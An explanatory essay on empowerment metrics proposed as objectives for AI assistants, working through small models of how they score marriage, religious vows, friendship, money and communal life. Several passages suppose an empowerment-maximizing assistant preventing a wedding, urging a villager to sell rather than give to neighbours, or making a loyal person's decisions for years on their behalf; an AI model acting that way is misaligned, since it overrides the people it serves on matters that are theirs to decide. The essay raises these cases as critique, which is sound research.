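# How empowerment metrics score commitment, attachment and place-bound lives

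## What is an empowerment metric, and what does it count?

An empowerment metric is a number that expresses how much influence a person, an animal or a robot could have over its own future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the best-known one in 2005. They wanted a rule that might guide a living thing when it has no particular task, and their answer was roughly to keep its options open. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to AI assistants, which often don't know what the people they are helping want. Several groups propose that, instead of guessing, an assistant should increase the person's empowerment by removing obstacles and creating options, and let the person choose among them.

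An empowerment metric usually counts the outcomes a person could bring about and weights them equally, so an assistant can use it without knowing the person's aims. Counting outcomes this way also causes a problem that some proponents acknowledge. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) notes that a family with a child has far fewer choices of where to go on vacation, and that nobody wants assistants to hinder families from having children. Much the same applies to a marriage vow, a religious vocation or a farm that its owner will not leave. How serious the problem is depends on exactly what the metrics count.

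### States, actions and information

All the metrics start from the same simple model of the world. A state describes the world at a given moment, in as much detail as the modeler chooses. An action is something the person can do in that state. A transition rule gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. If each action in a given state has exactly one result, the world is deterministic.

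The other ingredient is information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study messages sent over noisy lines. Its basic quantity, entropy, measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a draw among eight equally likely results has three, and a foregone conclusion has none. Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty shrinks when one learns something else. With $A$ for the action a person takes and $S$ for the state that follows,

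$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the later state and $H(S \mid A)$ is what remains of it once the action is known. The quantity is symmetric, which allows a second reading: it measures how well an onlooker who sees only the result could work out what the person did. If things would have turned out the same whatever the person did, the onlooker learns nothing and the mutual information is zero.

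### The 2005 definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat the world as a communication line. The agent sends a message by acting for $n$ steps and then reads the message back from its surroundings. Empowerment is the most information that could get through:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $S_n$ is the state $n$ steps later, and $p$ gives the probability of choosing each sequence of actions. Mutual information depends on $p$, and it is zero for someone who always does the same thing, however many other actions were available. The formula therefore takes the maximum over every possible $p$, which engineers call the channel capacity. The $p$ that gives this maximum is only a device for the calculation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that the score concerns what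 the agent could do to the world, whether or not it ever does it.

In the original version, the message ends at the agent's own senses. The abstract of *Keep Your Options Open*, a later paper by the same three (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), refers to "the options available and visible to the organism". The word "visible" affects the count. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are one outcome if the description includes only the visible page, and two if it also includes the feel of the hands. Work on AI assistance mostly replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world, but two outcomes still count separately only if they differ in the description.

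In a deterministic world, the action determines the resulting state, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero and the mutual information is just $H(S)$, the uncertainty about the resulting state. This uncertainty is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely, and the agent can always choose its action probabilities to make them so. Empowerment is this maximum, which is $\log_2 N$ for $N$ reachable states. For example, a traveler at a station with eight trains, each going to a different town, has an empowerment of $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. If all eight trains went to the same town, the traveler's empowerment would be zero.

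Extra actions therefore add no empowerment if they lead only to outcomes the agent could already reach. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv work this out for an agent on an endless grid that can step to any of the four neighboring squares or stay put. After one step it can be on any of 5 squares, after two steps on any of 13, and after five steps on any of 61. The agent can choose from 3,125 five-step sequences, but many end on the same square, so its five-step empowerment is only $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits.

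Because the score is logarithmic, each doubling of the reachable outcomes adds one bit. Going from one option to two therefore raises the score as much as going from 500 to 1,000, and losing half of one's options always lowers the score by one bit. The logarithm doesn't change how situations rank in a deterministic world, where whoever can reach more distinguishable states has the higher score.

Chance usually lowers empowerment. Suppose the trains are unreliable: nine times in ten the traveler reaches the town on the ticket, and otherwise ends up in one of the other seven, each equally likely. Knowing the ticket now leaves about 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the destination, so empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 2.25. If the ticket has no effect on the destination, empowerment falls to zero. But noise lowers empowerment only when it makes the results of different actions harder to tell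 apart. Suppose there are two buttons, and each gives one of two prizes with equal probability, neither of which the other button can give. The person controls only which pair the prize comes from, but the button can always be inferred from the prize. Empowerment is therefore one bit, the same as if each button always gave a single, different prize.

### What a person could do and what a person does

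*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that the literature has often treated as one. Potential empowerment is the influence a person could have from a given state, whatever they actually do, and Klyubin's formula measures this. Effective empowerment is the influence that a person's actual behavior has on the future. It is the same mutual information without the maximization. The paper illustrates the difference with an image like that of a hiker who could take any of a dozen trails down from a summit, and who uses that freedom by walking down one of them.

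Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any behavior could achieve from a given state, and a person's effective empowerment can be far below it. In the eight-train station, a commuter who boards the same train every morning has a potential empowerment of 3 bits and an effective empowerment of zero. A drifter who picks at random among four of the trains has an effective empowerment of 2 bits.

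Ji and colleagues also change the 2005 formula in two ways. They replace fixed sequences of actions with "skills", which are ways of behaving that respond to events. They also replace the state exactly $n$ steps away with one reached after a random number of steps, using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The look ahead stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so $\gamma = 0.9$ corresponds to a planning horizon of roughly ten steps.

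Designers of assistants tend to work with the effective version, partly because an assistant can observe how its user behaves, while the best use anyone could make of the same position is much harder to estimate. Myers and colleagues offer a more principled reason, which is that the effective version favors influence over the states a person's own behavior tends toward, rather than over every possible state. One drawback is that someone whose next move follows reliably from the situation sends no information by making it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reason that a programmer typing routine code has low empowerment because anyone could predict the next line, and so the assistant should type it. That is sensible for routine code, but the same measure applied to a whole life would give steadiness a low score, even when the person had chosen it.

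### Counting goals in place of outcomes

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham think that channel capacity misses what people mean by power, which is the ability to get what one might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a replacement, which they build in stages. A goal, for them, is simply a set of states: those in which the person would count it as attained. For each possible goal $g$ they define a capability $C$ by looking one step ahead at a time:

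- If the present state already satisfies the goal, $C = 1$.
- If events have come to an end without satisfying it, $C = 0$.
- Otherwise $C$ is the discount factor times the average $C$ of the states that may come next.

$C$ is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal the person is certain to attain in three steps has $C = 0.9^3$, about 0.73.

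They then combine the capabilities into one figure for the person's power:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

If a person can attain any of $k$ goals for certain and without delay, each term is 1 and the result is $\log_2 k$, just as for empowerment in a deterministic world. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) governs how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham argue from a list of axioms that it must exceed 1, and they favor 2. Suppose someone can attain one goal for certain and two others with an even chance each. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$, so the person in effect has one and a half goals within reach, or 0.58 bits. With $\zeta = 1$, each even chance would count as 0.5, and the sum would be 2.

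Part of their case for setting $\zeta = 2$ is symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes scores $\log_2 k$. At that value of $\zeta$, someone for whom chance alone picks among the same outcomes scores $-\log_2 k$. Channel capacity is never negative, so it gives zero both to a person whose outcome is left to chance and to a person with only one possible outcome.

The table applies both formulas to small cases. Each has one goal for each outcome, no delay, and a person who always picks the best action for their current goal.

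| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, whatever the person does | 0 | 0 |
| Two outcomes, each available for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Eight outcomes, each available for certain | 3 | 3 |
| Eight outcomes, one attempt in ten goes astray | 2.25 | 2.70 |
| Two buttons, each a coin toss between its own two prizes | 1 | 0 |
| Two outcomes, and a coin decides regardless | 0 | −1 |

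The row with the two buttons shows the disagreement best. Channel capacity gives a choice between two sure results the same score as a choice between two coin tosses. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, holds that the choice between sure results should count for more, and uses the comparison to explain the exponent.

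The two measures also differ in how they model the person's choices. Klyubin's maximum is calculated as if nothing limited how the person chooses. Heitzig and Potham calculate $C$ from a model of how the person would actually behave if they had the goal, including slips and habits. Suppose that people choose less reliably as menus get longer, and consider a moderately careful chooser (3 on the standard scale Heitzig and Potham use). Offered 19 options, this person picks the wanted one a little over half the time; offered 100, about one time in six. Going from 19 options to 100 raises empowerment from 4.2 bits to 6.6 but lowers goal-attainment power from 2.4 bits to 1.5. An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore keep adding options, while one that maximized goal-attainment power would stop at about 19.

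These differences all concern chance, delay and human error. When a person can bring about each of several outcomes promptly and without fail, and each outcome is a possible goal, both scores equal the logarithm of the number of those outcomes.

### Why give an assistant such an objective?

The usual plan for a helpful machine is to have it work out what a person wants and then help bring that about. In one version, the assistance game, the human and the machine share an objective that only the human knows, and the machine learns about it by watching the human act. Myers and colleagues list the ways this inference can go wrong. People pursue their goals badly, do not always know what those goals are, and change them. A highly competent machine that pursues a slightly mistaken version of someone's objective may do serious harm.

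*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a robot controls four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals misreads the person's movements and opens B. A robot that works from empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person would not fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C, so opening either one would add no outcome the person could reach. The person gets through without the robot inferring where they were headed. In simulations by Du and colleagues, however, goal inference did better when the list of candidate goals was short and contained the right one.

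Part of their argument would also hold even if the machine guessed perfectly. If a person's hallway is full of heavy objects, a robot could carry the person to the far end or move the objects aside. The person can get there either way, but acts for themselves only if the robot clears the path. Heitzig and Potham take the point about uncertainty further. They hold that human goals change and can't be identified from behavior alone, and they would have the machine form no beliefs about what a given person currently wants. Their working hypothesis, which they present as something to explore, is that such a machine could be both useful and safe. They call for independent attempts to break the scheme.

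Myers and colleagues prove that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a fixed multiple of a person's average reward, provided that every possible pattern of rewards is equally likely, every state is reachable, the person tends to choose better-rewarded actions, and the horizon is long enough. Raising empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on how well people do on average across all the things they might have wanted. Ji and colleagues prove a related bound for potential empowerment, but warn against using it to rank positions. In one of their examples, a position with two sharply separate outcomes has more empowerment than a position with three less distinct ones, although the second position serves a person better on average. The theorems also depend on all rewards being equally likely, which is a large assumption to make about human beings.

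In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Du and colleagues replaced the full calculation of empowerment with one that takes less computation, the spread of end states over random trial runs, and were the first to test an empowerment-based assistant successfully with real users. Myers and colleagues found a way to estimate effective empowerment in more complex settings, such as a cooperative cooking game. Ellis and colleagues applied the approach to language models with a coding assistant that writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective for a machine that deals with many people at once, combining their individual power over time and giving the most weight to those who have the least.

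Designers still have to use judgment in choosing the horizon, the description of the world and, in Heitzig and Potham's scheme, the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham admit that this set can distort the score if some goals come in many more variants than others. The assistant no longer needs to judge which outcome a particular person wants. But Salge and colleagues, who advocate the measure, acknowledge that an empowerment-maximizing algorithm will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state is not highly empowered.

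## Why does a settled life score lower than an unattached one?

In a May 2013 *New Yorker* article, *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked a new theory that intelligent behavior comes, roughly, from keeping as many futures open as possible. They objected that people deliberately restrict their options when they marry, and that this does not make marrying irrational. The objection applies to empowerment with little change, though Marcus and Davis were not writing about it.

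Their target had appeared a few weeks earlier. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a physical system toward states with more varied futures. They consider every path the system might follow over the next stretch of time, of length $\tau$, and calculate the entropy of that whole collection of paths, $S_c$. The force is

$$F = T_c \, \nabla S_c(\tau),$$

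where $T_c$ sets the strength and $\nabla$ (the gradient) gives the direction in which the entropy rises fastest. In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the center, where it was farthest from the walls. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it there, because the pole can most easily reach any other angle from that position. In a puzzle modeled on tests of tool use in animals, a large disc knocked a small one into a narrow tube and so freed a third disc that was stuck inside. In another, two discs pulled on both ends of a string at once to bring an object within reach. Nobody had programmed any of these goals.

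The marriage objection is stronger against some versions of the claim than others. The paper offers its force as a possible general model of adaptive behavior, while Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the work was "a grand unified theory of intelligence". The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended the paper as a what-if exercise that physicists often find useful, but thought a video promoting Wissner-Gross's start-up went too far. Marriage is no objection to a what-if exercise, but it does count against a theory that equates intelligence with keeping options open, because such a theory implies that anyone who knowingly marries is acting somewhat unintelligently. People who design assistants can reject that theory and agree that people often give up options sensibly, but they still have a problem, because a wedding may lower the score they built the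 assistant to raise.

### Eight towns

A small model shows why a settled life scores lower. It has eight towns, including H and K, and moves in yearly steps. Each year, a single person can stay single and live in any of the eight towns, or marry in their current town. A couple in H can stay, move together to K, or separate, which takes the whole year and leaves both single in H. Every choice succeeds, so the model is deterministic. A state records a person's town and whether they are married.

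Now compare two people who both live in H this year:

| Person in H | Possible states a year from now | States | Empowerment (bits) | Towns | Empowerment if only towns count (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single in any of the eight towns, or married in H | 9 | 3.17 | 8 | 3 |
| Married | Married in H, married in K, or single in H | 3 | 1.58 | 2 | 1 |

The married person can reach a third as many states as the unattached one, and so scores about 1.6 bits lower. If the state description includes only the town and not marital status, the gap widens to 2 bits.

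Marriage removes seven states, one for single life in each of the other towns, but it adds married life in K, which the single person can't reach within a year. The size of the penalty therefore depends on what couples in this world can do. If they could move together to any of the eight towns, the married person could be married in any of them or single in H. That makes 9 states, as many as the single person has, so the penalty would disappear. If the law did not allow separation, the married person would have 2 states and a score of one bit. The penalty also depends on the one-year horizon, because someone who separates this year could be living single in any town the year after.

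The model also assumes that the spouse goes along with whatever the person decides. If the spouse instead agrees to a move only half the time, and both otherwise stay in H, the married person's empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1.17. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power happens to fall to the same figure if one ignores delay and counts each state as one goal. Two goals are certain and the third has an even chance, so with their preferred exponent of 2 the sum is $1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25$, and $\log_2 2.25$ is 1.17.

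The figures in the table measure empowerment. Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory, which Marcus and Davis attacked, would produce the same figures only if the model included some randomness. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that their force vanishes when a system and its surroundings are deterministic, because only one path then leads forward from each state and the paths have no entropy. If each person in H picks among their available options at random, with equal probability, the entropy of the coming year's path is 3.17 bits for the single person and 1.58 for the married one, the same as in the table.

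This agreement may be why a commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, described empowerment as essentially the same concept. Salge and colleagues more carefully call causal entropic forcing a simpler "proto-empowerment". The main difference is that empowerment counts only the variability an agent controls. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) describes a form of empowerment that resembles causal entropic forcing, except that the agent selects the first action and the calculation excludes any later variability outside its control. Suppose an employer sends a couple to one of eight towns, chosen at random, every year, whatever they ask for. Their possible paths for the year have 3 bits of entropy, but their empowerment is zero because they can't influence where they go. Marriage can lower both scores, but only causal entropy rises when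 a couple's life becomes more subject to chance.

Kappen (2013) objected in *Comment* that if time moves in discrete steps and the noise is the same in every state, the path entropy is the same from every starting point, so there is no force. This result doesn't apply to the eight towns, because a single person there chooses at random among more options than a married person does.

A commitment can lower a person's score by ruling out outcomes, by using up resources that would have brought other outcomes within reach, or by making the person's behavior easy to predict. The distinction matters because an assistant can sometimes make up for the lost resources without changing the commitment, and because predictability affects only some scores.

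### Outcomes cut off

In the eight-town example, the married person can't be single in K next year, because no action leads there. Any rule that makes an outcome unreachable lowers the count. If the couple must stay in H while an elderly parent is alive, and nothing could release them from that duty, the only two states left are staying married in H and separating, however much money they have.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory describes the same effect in physical terms. Their diagram shows a force pointing away from a region that the system's paths cannot enter. A particle in a box moves to the center for the same reason. A binding vow works like a wall of that box, so a person who followed the force would avoid making one.

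But people can break vows. A couple who have promised never to separate, in a country where separation is legal and easy, can still bring about all three states in the table. Unless the modeler decides that breaking the promise is not a real option, their potential empowerment is 1.58 bits, the same as without the promise. A promise that relies only on the couple's resolve can lower their score only by changing how they behave.

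### Resources used up

Marriage and vocation also take time, money and energy that could have gone toward something else. Suppose moving to another town now costs a year's savings, and a single person in H has none left. This person can only stay single in H or marry there, so their score is one bit instead of 3.17. The score is the same whether the savings were spent on a friend's wedding, a sick relative or gambling.

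One can often tell the two kinds of loss apart by asking whether replacing the resources would raise the score. The model includes no reason why the couple can move only to K. Perhaps K is the only other town with work for them both, or perhaps they could work anywhere but can afford only the shortest move. In the second case, a grant large enough to cover any move would raise the married person's score from 1.58 bits to 3.17, with the marriage intact. If the limit is a duty to live near a parent, the grant would have no effect, and the score would rise only if somebody relaxed the duty.

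*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has fewer vacation options after having a child, which probably involves both kinds of loss. Three fares cost more than two, and an assistant could help by finding cheaper ones. Some trips are unsuitable for an infant at any price. A babysitter might make a few of those possible for the parents, but the family would no longer be taking the trip together. An assistant would do the family no harm by starting with the losses it could make good. But it would have no reason under the formula to stop there, because a bit gained by loosening a tie counts as much as a bit gained by paying for a ticket.

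### Predictability

Effective empowerment depends on what a person actually does, so it can fall even when every option remains open. Ellis and colleagues show why with a short derivation. With $A$ for what the person does and $S^+$ for the future state,

$$I(A;S^+) = H(A) - H(A \mid S^+) \le H(A).$$

An action can't carry more information into the future than there was uncertainty about the action to begin with.

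Take two married people in H who have the same three states within reach. The loyal one stays with probability 0.99 each year and separates with probability 0.01. The other cannot decide, and is equally likely to stay or separate. The loyal person's effective empowerment is at most

$$0.99 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.99} + 0.01 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 \text{ bits},$$

and the undecided person's is 1 bit. Both reach these limits here, because next year's state reveals what each of them chose. Loyalty therefore scores less than a twelfth of what indecision scores. About four-fifths of the loyal person's small total comes from the one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving, so someone who was certain to stay would score exactly zero.

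Making a commitment can score higher than keeping it. Suppose a single person in H is equally likely to marry this year or to stay there unmarried. That choice adds one bit, and each later year of loyalty adds almost nothing. Someone whom everybody always expected to marry their childhood sweetheart doesn't get even the first bit. Myers and colleagues define effective empowerment over time as a sum of such contributions, with later ones discounted, so a long, steady marriage adds many very small terms.

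Ji and colleagues use a definition of empowerment based on whole ways of behaving instead of single actions. Under this definition, someone who picks evenly between a settled plan to stay and a settled plan to leave still gets one bit, while someone who has no plan and stays or leaves at random gets none. This removes the reward for dithering, but someone who nearly always follows the plan to stay still scores close to zero.

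Because predictable actions have low value under the metric, Ellis and colleagues train a coding assistant to complete the longest stretch of a program whose estimated probability stays above a threshold, which was about 80 percent in their simulated experiments. In the marriage example, the same rule would let an assistant decide for the loyal person to stay for the next 22 years before it handed back control, since $0.99^{22}$ is just above 0.80. It would leave all of the undecided person's choices to them.

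The rule seems to work well in programming, where hardly anyone cares who types a closing bracket. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than the alternative. Ellis and colleagues suggest that assistants in other settings might also predict a person's actions and take them on the person's behalf. That could suit paying a regular bill. It is much less suitable for remembering an anniversary or sitting with a sick husband, because it usually matters that the person does these things themselves, even when they predictably would.

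### Which scores fall, and for whom

Potential empowerment depends only on what a person could do, so predictability doesn't affect it, and the loyal person and the undecided one both score 1.58 bits. That score is also the upper limit on their effective empowerment. Losing outcomes or spending resources lowers the limit, while predictability keeps a person's effective empowerment below it. Extra options may therefore make little difference to a predictable person. If the couple gained the right to move to all the other towns, the loyal person's effective empowerment would stay at 0.08 bits unless their behavior changed too.

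Goal-attainment power depends on why the person is predictable. Heitzig and Potham's method measures how well the loyal person could attain the goal of being single in H by modelling how they would behave if they had that goal. If they would separate, the goal is fully attainable and their loyalty does not lower their score. If fear or habit would keep them in the marriage even when they wanted to leave, the score falls. This is an advantage over effective empowerment, which gives the same 0.08 bits to a contented spouse and to a trapped one who is equally likely to stay.

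| Score | Outcomes cut off | Resources used up | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | Lowers it | Lowers it | No effect |
| Effective empowerment | Lowers the ceiling | Lowers the ceiling | Lowers it |
| Goal-attainment power | Lowers it | Lowers it | Lowers it only if the person would fail to act on a different goal |
| Causal path entropy | Lowers it | Lowers it | Lowers it if the model includes the person's habits |

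A vocation can lower the scores in the same ways. Suppose a woman in H joins a religious order that has one house in H and another in K. Each year she may live in either house or leave the order, and leaving takes the year, as separation does. She has three reachable states and 1.58 bits, the same as the married person. If her vow of obedience means that a superior chooses the house, and she cannot predict the choice, she controls only whether she remains in the order, so her empowerment is one bit. Her goal-attainment power falls further, to 0.58 bits, because she has only an even chance of living in whichever house she prefers.

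If she also takes a vow of poverty, she gives up money that could have made other outcomes possible. Unlike the couple who couldn't afford to move, she can't accept a grant to replace it without breaking the vow, so the test of replacing the resources fails here. And if the order has a strict timetable, her effective empowerment on an ordinary day is close to zero, even if she could leave that morning.

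A cellist who practices six hours a day has made no vow, and no rule prevents her from studying law instead. Her commitment limits her mainly by using up time. An assistant could give her money or take over her errands, but couldn't give back the ten years she has already spent practicing. But those years also let her give concerts that only a trained cellist can give, so her potential empowerment may be higher or lower than if she had never started. Her effective empowerment is easier to judge. If everyone who knows her can predict that she will be playing at nine tomorrow morning, her choice to play carries almost no information, and she would score higher if she were less sure that she wanted to play.

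## Why do money and other general-purpose means score so high?

Money scores high because its owner can exchange it for many other things. Savings can pay for a train journey, a course of study or a wedding, but none of these can be turned back into savings at anything like the same rate. When people can exchange one resource for another but can't reverse the exchange, whoever holds the first can reach everything the second makes possible, as long as the planning horizon leaves time for the exchange. The first resource's option count is therefore at least as high as the second's, and usually higher. Literacy, good health, spare time and the freedom to move between towns have some of the same advantage.

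### Three units and four goods

Imagine a person with three units of money and a shop that sells four goods at one unit each. Over the coming year, the person can buy any mixture of the goods, including several of the same one, and can save whatever they don't spend. Call each possible result, purchases and savings together, a bundle. With $m$ units and $n$ goods, the number of bundles is

$$\binom{m+n}{n} = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!},$$

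because savings behave like one extra good, and the formula counts the ways of dividing $m$ identical units among $n+1$ uses. Three units and four goods give 35 bundles, or 5.13 bits of empowerment.

Suppose the person now spends two units on a wedding, which the shop doesn't sell. The remaining unit can buy one of the four goods or stay in the bank, which leaves 5 bundles, or 2.32 bits. The wedding has removed six-sevenths of the bundles, and none of those left includes the marriage, because a bundle lists only goods and savings.

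Adding marital status to the state description lets the metric distinguish married from unmarried futures, but this may not change the couple's score. If they can't separate, all 5 of their possible futures are married ones, so the count is still 5. If they can separate freely, each bundle can occur with or without the marriage, which makes 10 states, or 3.32 bits. The single person's score also rises, because marrying now counts as a distinct outcome. The 35 unmarried bundles plus 5 married ones make 40 states, or 5.32 bits. (This ignores anyone who marries and separates in the same year.) The gap narrows from 2.81 bits to 2, but the marriage raises the couple's score only because they could end it.

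The gap also depends on how many goods are for sale. If the shop sells eight goods instead of four, three units give 165 bundles and one unit gives 9, so the gap grows from 2.81 bits to 4.20. The wedding costs the same and the marriage is no different, so the couple give up more bits only because there is more to buy.

Money's advantage over other resources of equal value is just as large. Three vouchers for a single good might cost the same as the three units of money, but the holder can only choose how many to redeem, so there are 4 outcomes, or 2 bits. A vocation similarly turns time and savings, which have many uses, into a skill with few. The cellist's ten years of practice are worth a great deal, but almost entirely in music.

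### From money to power

People who favor empowerment as an objective treat the link between money and options as evidence for it. Jacob Cannell argues that an AI could serve people's long-term interests mostly by maximizing their empowerment. Cannell compares humans seeking wealth with bacteria swimming toward sugar and chimpanzees seeking status. In Cannell's view, all three behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, and people pursue money because it gives them more options.

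How many options each extra unit of money adds depends on what money can buy. In the shop, the first unit adds 2.32 bits, the second 1.58 and the third 1.22. Heitzig and Potham suggest that bits could instead grow linearly with money if people spend it on paying others to make independent choices in their favor. Suppose each unit hires someone to settle one yes-or-no question as the employer wishes. Three units then give eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits, and every further unit adds another bit.

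In the shop model, spending two units on a wedding lowers empowerment by 2.81 bits for someone with three units, but by only about 0.11 bits for someone with 100. In the model where money hires people, each of them loses 2 bits. The shop model is probably closer to most couples' finances. The hiring model fits someone rich enough to have bought everything they want and to have started paying for control over other people's decisions.

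Heitzig and Potham's way of combining many people's power favors equal shares. With $I_h$ for the power of each person $h$, the total is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the total favors those with little power. Take $\xi = 1$, let each unit of money give one bit, and divide four units between two people. An equal split gives $P = 1$. A split of three and one gives 0.68, and giving everything to one person gives −0.09. Heitzig and Potham expect the machine to prefer an equal split unless extra money brings power at a steeply increasing rate. They also prove that, when two people have one bit each and $\xi = 1$, no gain to one of them can make up for the other's losing that bit. With $\xi = 2$, even unlimited gains to three others would not make up for it.

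This preference for equality can give the machine a reason to help someone whose commitment has left them with little, but a stronger reason to prevent the commitment. Suppose two friends have three units each, so that $P = 2$, and one of them spends two units on a wedding. $P$ falls to 0.68. Moving a unit from the single friend to the newlywed would raise it to 1, but preventing the wedding would have kept it at 2.

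### Can spending on friends pay for itself?

One objection is that an assistant with this objective would want its user to accumulate money. Cannell replies that spending money on friends converts financial empowerment into social empowerment. This is true of some spending, and we can use the shop example to roughly estimate the exchange rate.

Suppose the person spends one of the three units on dinners with a friend. The remaining two units give 15 bundles. The friend will do at most one favor during the year, such as lending a van or finding the person a job interview, and the person can combine any favor with any bundle.

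| Use of the first unit | Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for the shop or savings | 35 | 5.13 |
| Spent on a friend who can do no favors | 15 | 3.91 |
| Spent on a friend who can do one kind of favor | 30 | 4.91 |
| Spent on a friend who can do two kinds of favor | 45 | 5.49 |

Empowerment can therefore include social ties, and a friend who can do two different favors adds more to it than the dinners take away. If the friend comes through only half the time, each favor adds a quarter as much to goal-attainment power with Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2. The friend would then have to offer six kinds of favor to make up for the dinners.

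An empowerment metric scores a friend only by what the friend can do for the person. A new acquaintance with a van and good contacts scores higher than a childhood friend who has only a van. A dying friend whom the person visits every evening may add nothing to the score. A paid helper who did the same favors as a friend would score exactly as high. The metric therefore leaves out attachment, because someone who is attached to a friend would not accept a similar substitute.

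By the same arithmetic, the marriage would have to multiply the 5 remaining bundles by seven to make up for the two units lost at the wedding. A second income or a well-connected family might do that, and Cannell's reply would then hold for that marriage. But a happy marriage between two poor people with no useful relatives would still show a loss.

### Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers argued over a very similar claim in the 1970s. John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains that people who don't know what they value have nothing to aim at. Rawls's solution was a list of primary goods, which he took any rational person to want whatever else they wanted. The list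 includes rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. Designers of an assistant face much the same difficulty when the user's goals are unknown, and they also respond by providing general-purpose means.

*Personal Continuity and Instrumental Rationality in Rawls' Theory of Justice* (Piper, 1987) summarizes two objections to Rawls from 1973. Adina Schwartz argued that if people behind the veil prefer more primary goods to fewer, they will help create a society built on the preference for more wealth, and that one of them may find this society unacceptable when she discovers that she is a socialist. Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favors individualistic lives over those whose value depends on relationships among people. Someone might agree to Rawls's principles behind the veil and later find that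 they violate her deepest convictions.

Kis illustrates the objection by comparing two kinds of society that both protect basic rights. One relies on private property, markets and associations that people join and leave freely. In the other, people share overlapping claims to property, owe open-ended help to particular relatives and neighbors, and belong to communities from birth. Incomes will probably grow faster in the first, but members of the second may think that self-respect comes from belonging, so they may not see higher incomes and freer association as an improvement.

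Empowerment does somewhat better than a measure of income here, because it counts outcomes regardless of how a person reaches them. If a villager's cousins will reliably rebuild a burned barn, the rebuilt barn counts as much as one that insurance would pay for. But the villager's own duties to the cousins lower the score, and the option of leaving would raise it.

Rawls answered his critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He held that his theory must be fair to persons, who can form and revise their ideas of the good, and not to the ideas themselves. People in a just society may set up religious communities and live as communally as they like. Some ways of life may fail to attract followers, but Rawls doubted that we should regret the loss of one that can't survive where people are free and tolerate one another. In an earlier passage, which Piper quotes, he accepted that some people might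 "for religious or other reasons" not want more primary goods, but replied that nobody has to take a larger share.

Will Kymlicka later defended Rawls along similar lines, arguing that communal lives become expensive only when too few other people choose them. Kis replies that people can destroy a communal order without choosing to. In one of his scenarios, villagers who have had a good year sell part of their surplus instead of giving it to neighbors in need. Each expects the others to go on giving. When too many sell, the system of gifts collapses and the needy have to borrow. Kis doesn't discuss AI, but an assistant that tried to increase one villager's number of options would recommend selling, because the sale adds money while the neighbors' help still seems secure.

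Michael Sandel objected that Rawls treats people as separate from their ends and ties, so that every attachment is something they have chosen and could give up. But a person may belong to a family, a people or a faith without choosing it, and may be unable to say who they are without mentioning it. Sandel calls the separate self "unencumbered", and in an essay based on a 1996 lecture he connects this ideal with Americans' growing sense of disempowerment. By disempowerment he means a loss of power to govern themselves together, which is almost the opposite of what the metrics measure. In the eight towns, removing a tie to a parent raised a person's score.

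Sandel also argued that Rawls's individualism undermines his case for sharing. As Partisan Review (1984) described the argument, Rawls treats natural talents as a common asset, but it is unclear what gives separate individuals the right to treat one another's talents that way. One could ask the same about moving a unit of money from the single friend to the newlywed. Heitzig and Potham support such transfers with the axiom that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, but they don't say what the two people owe each other.

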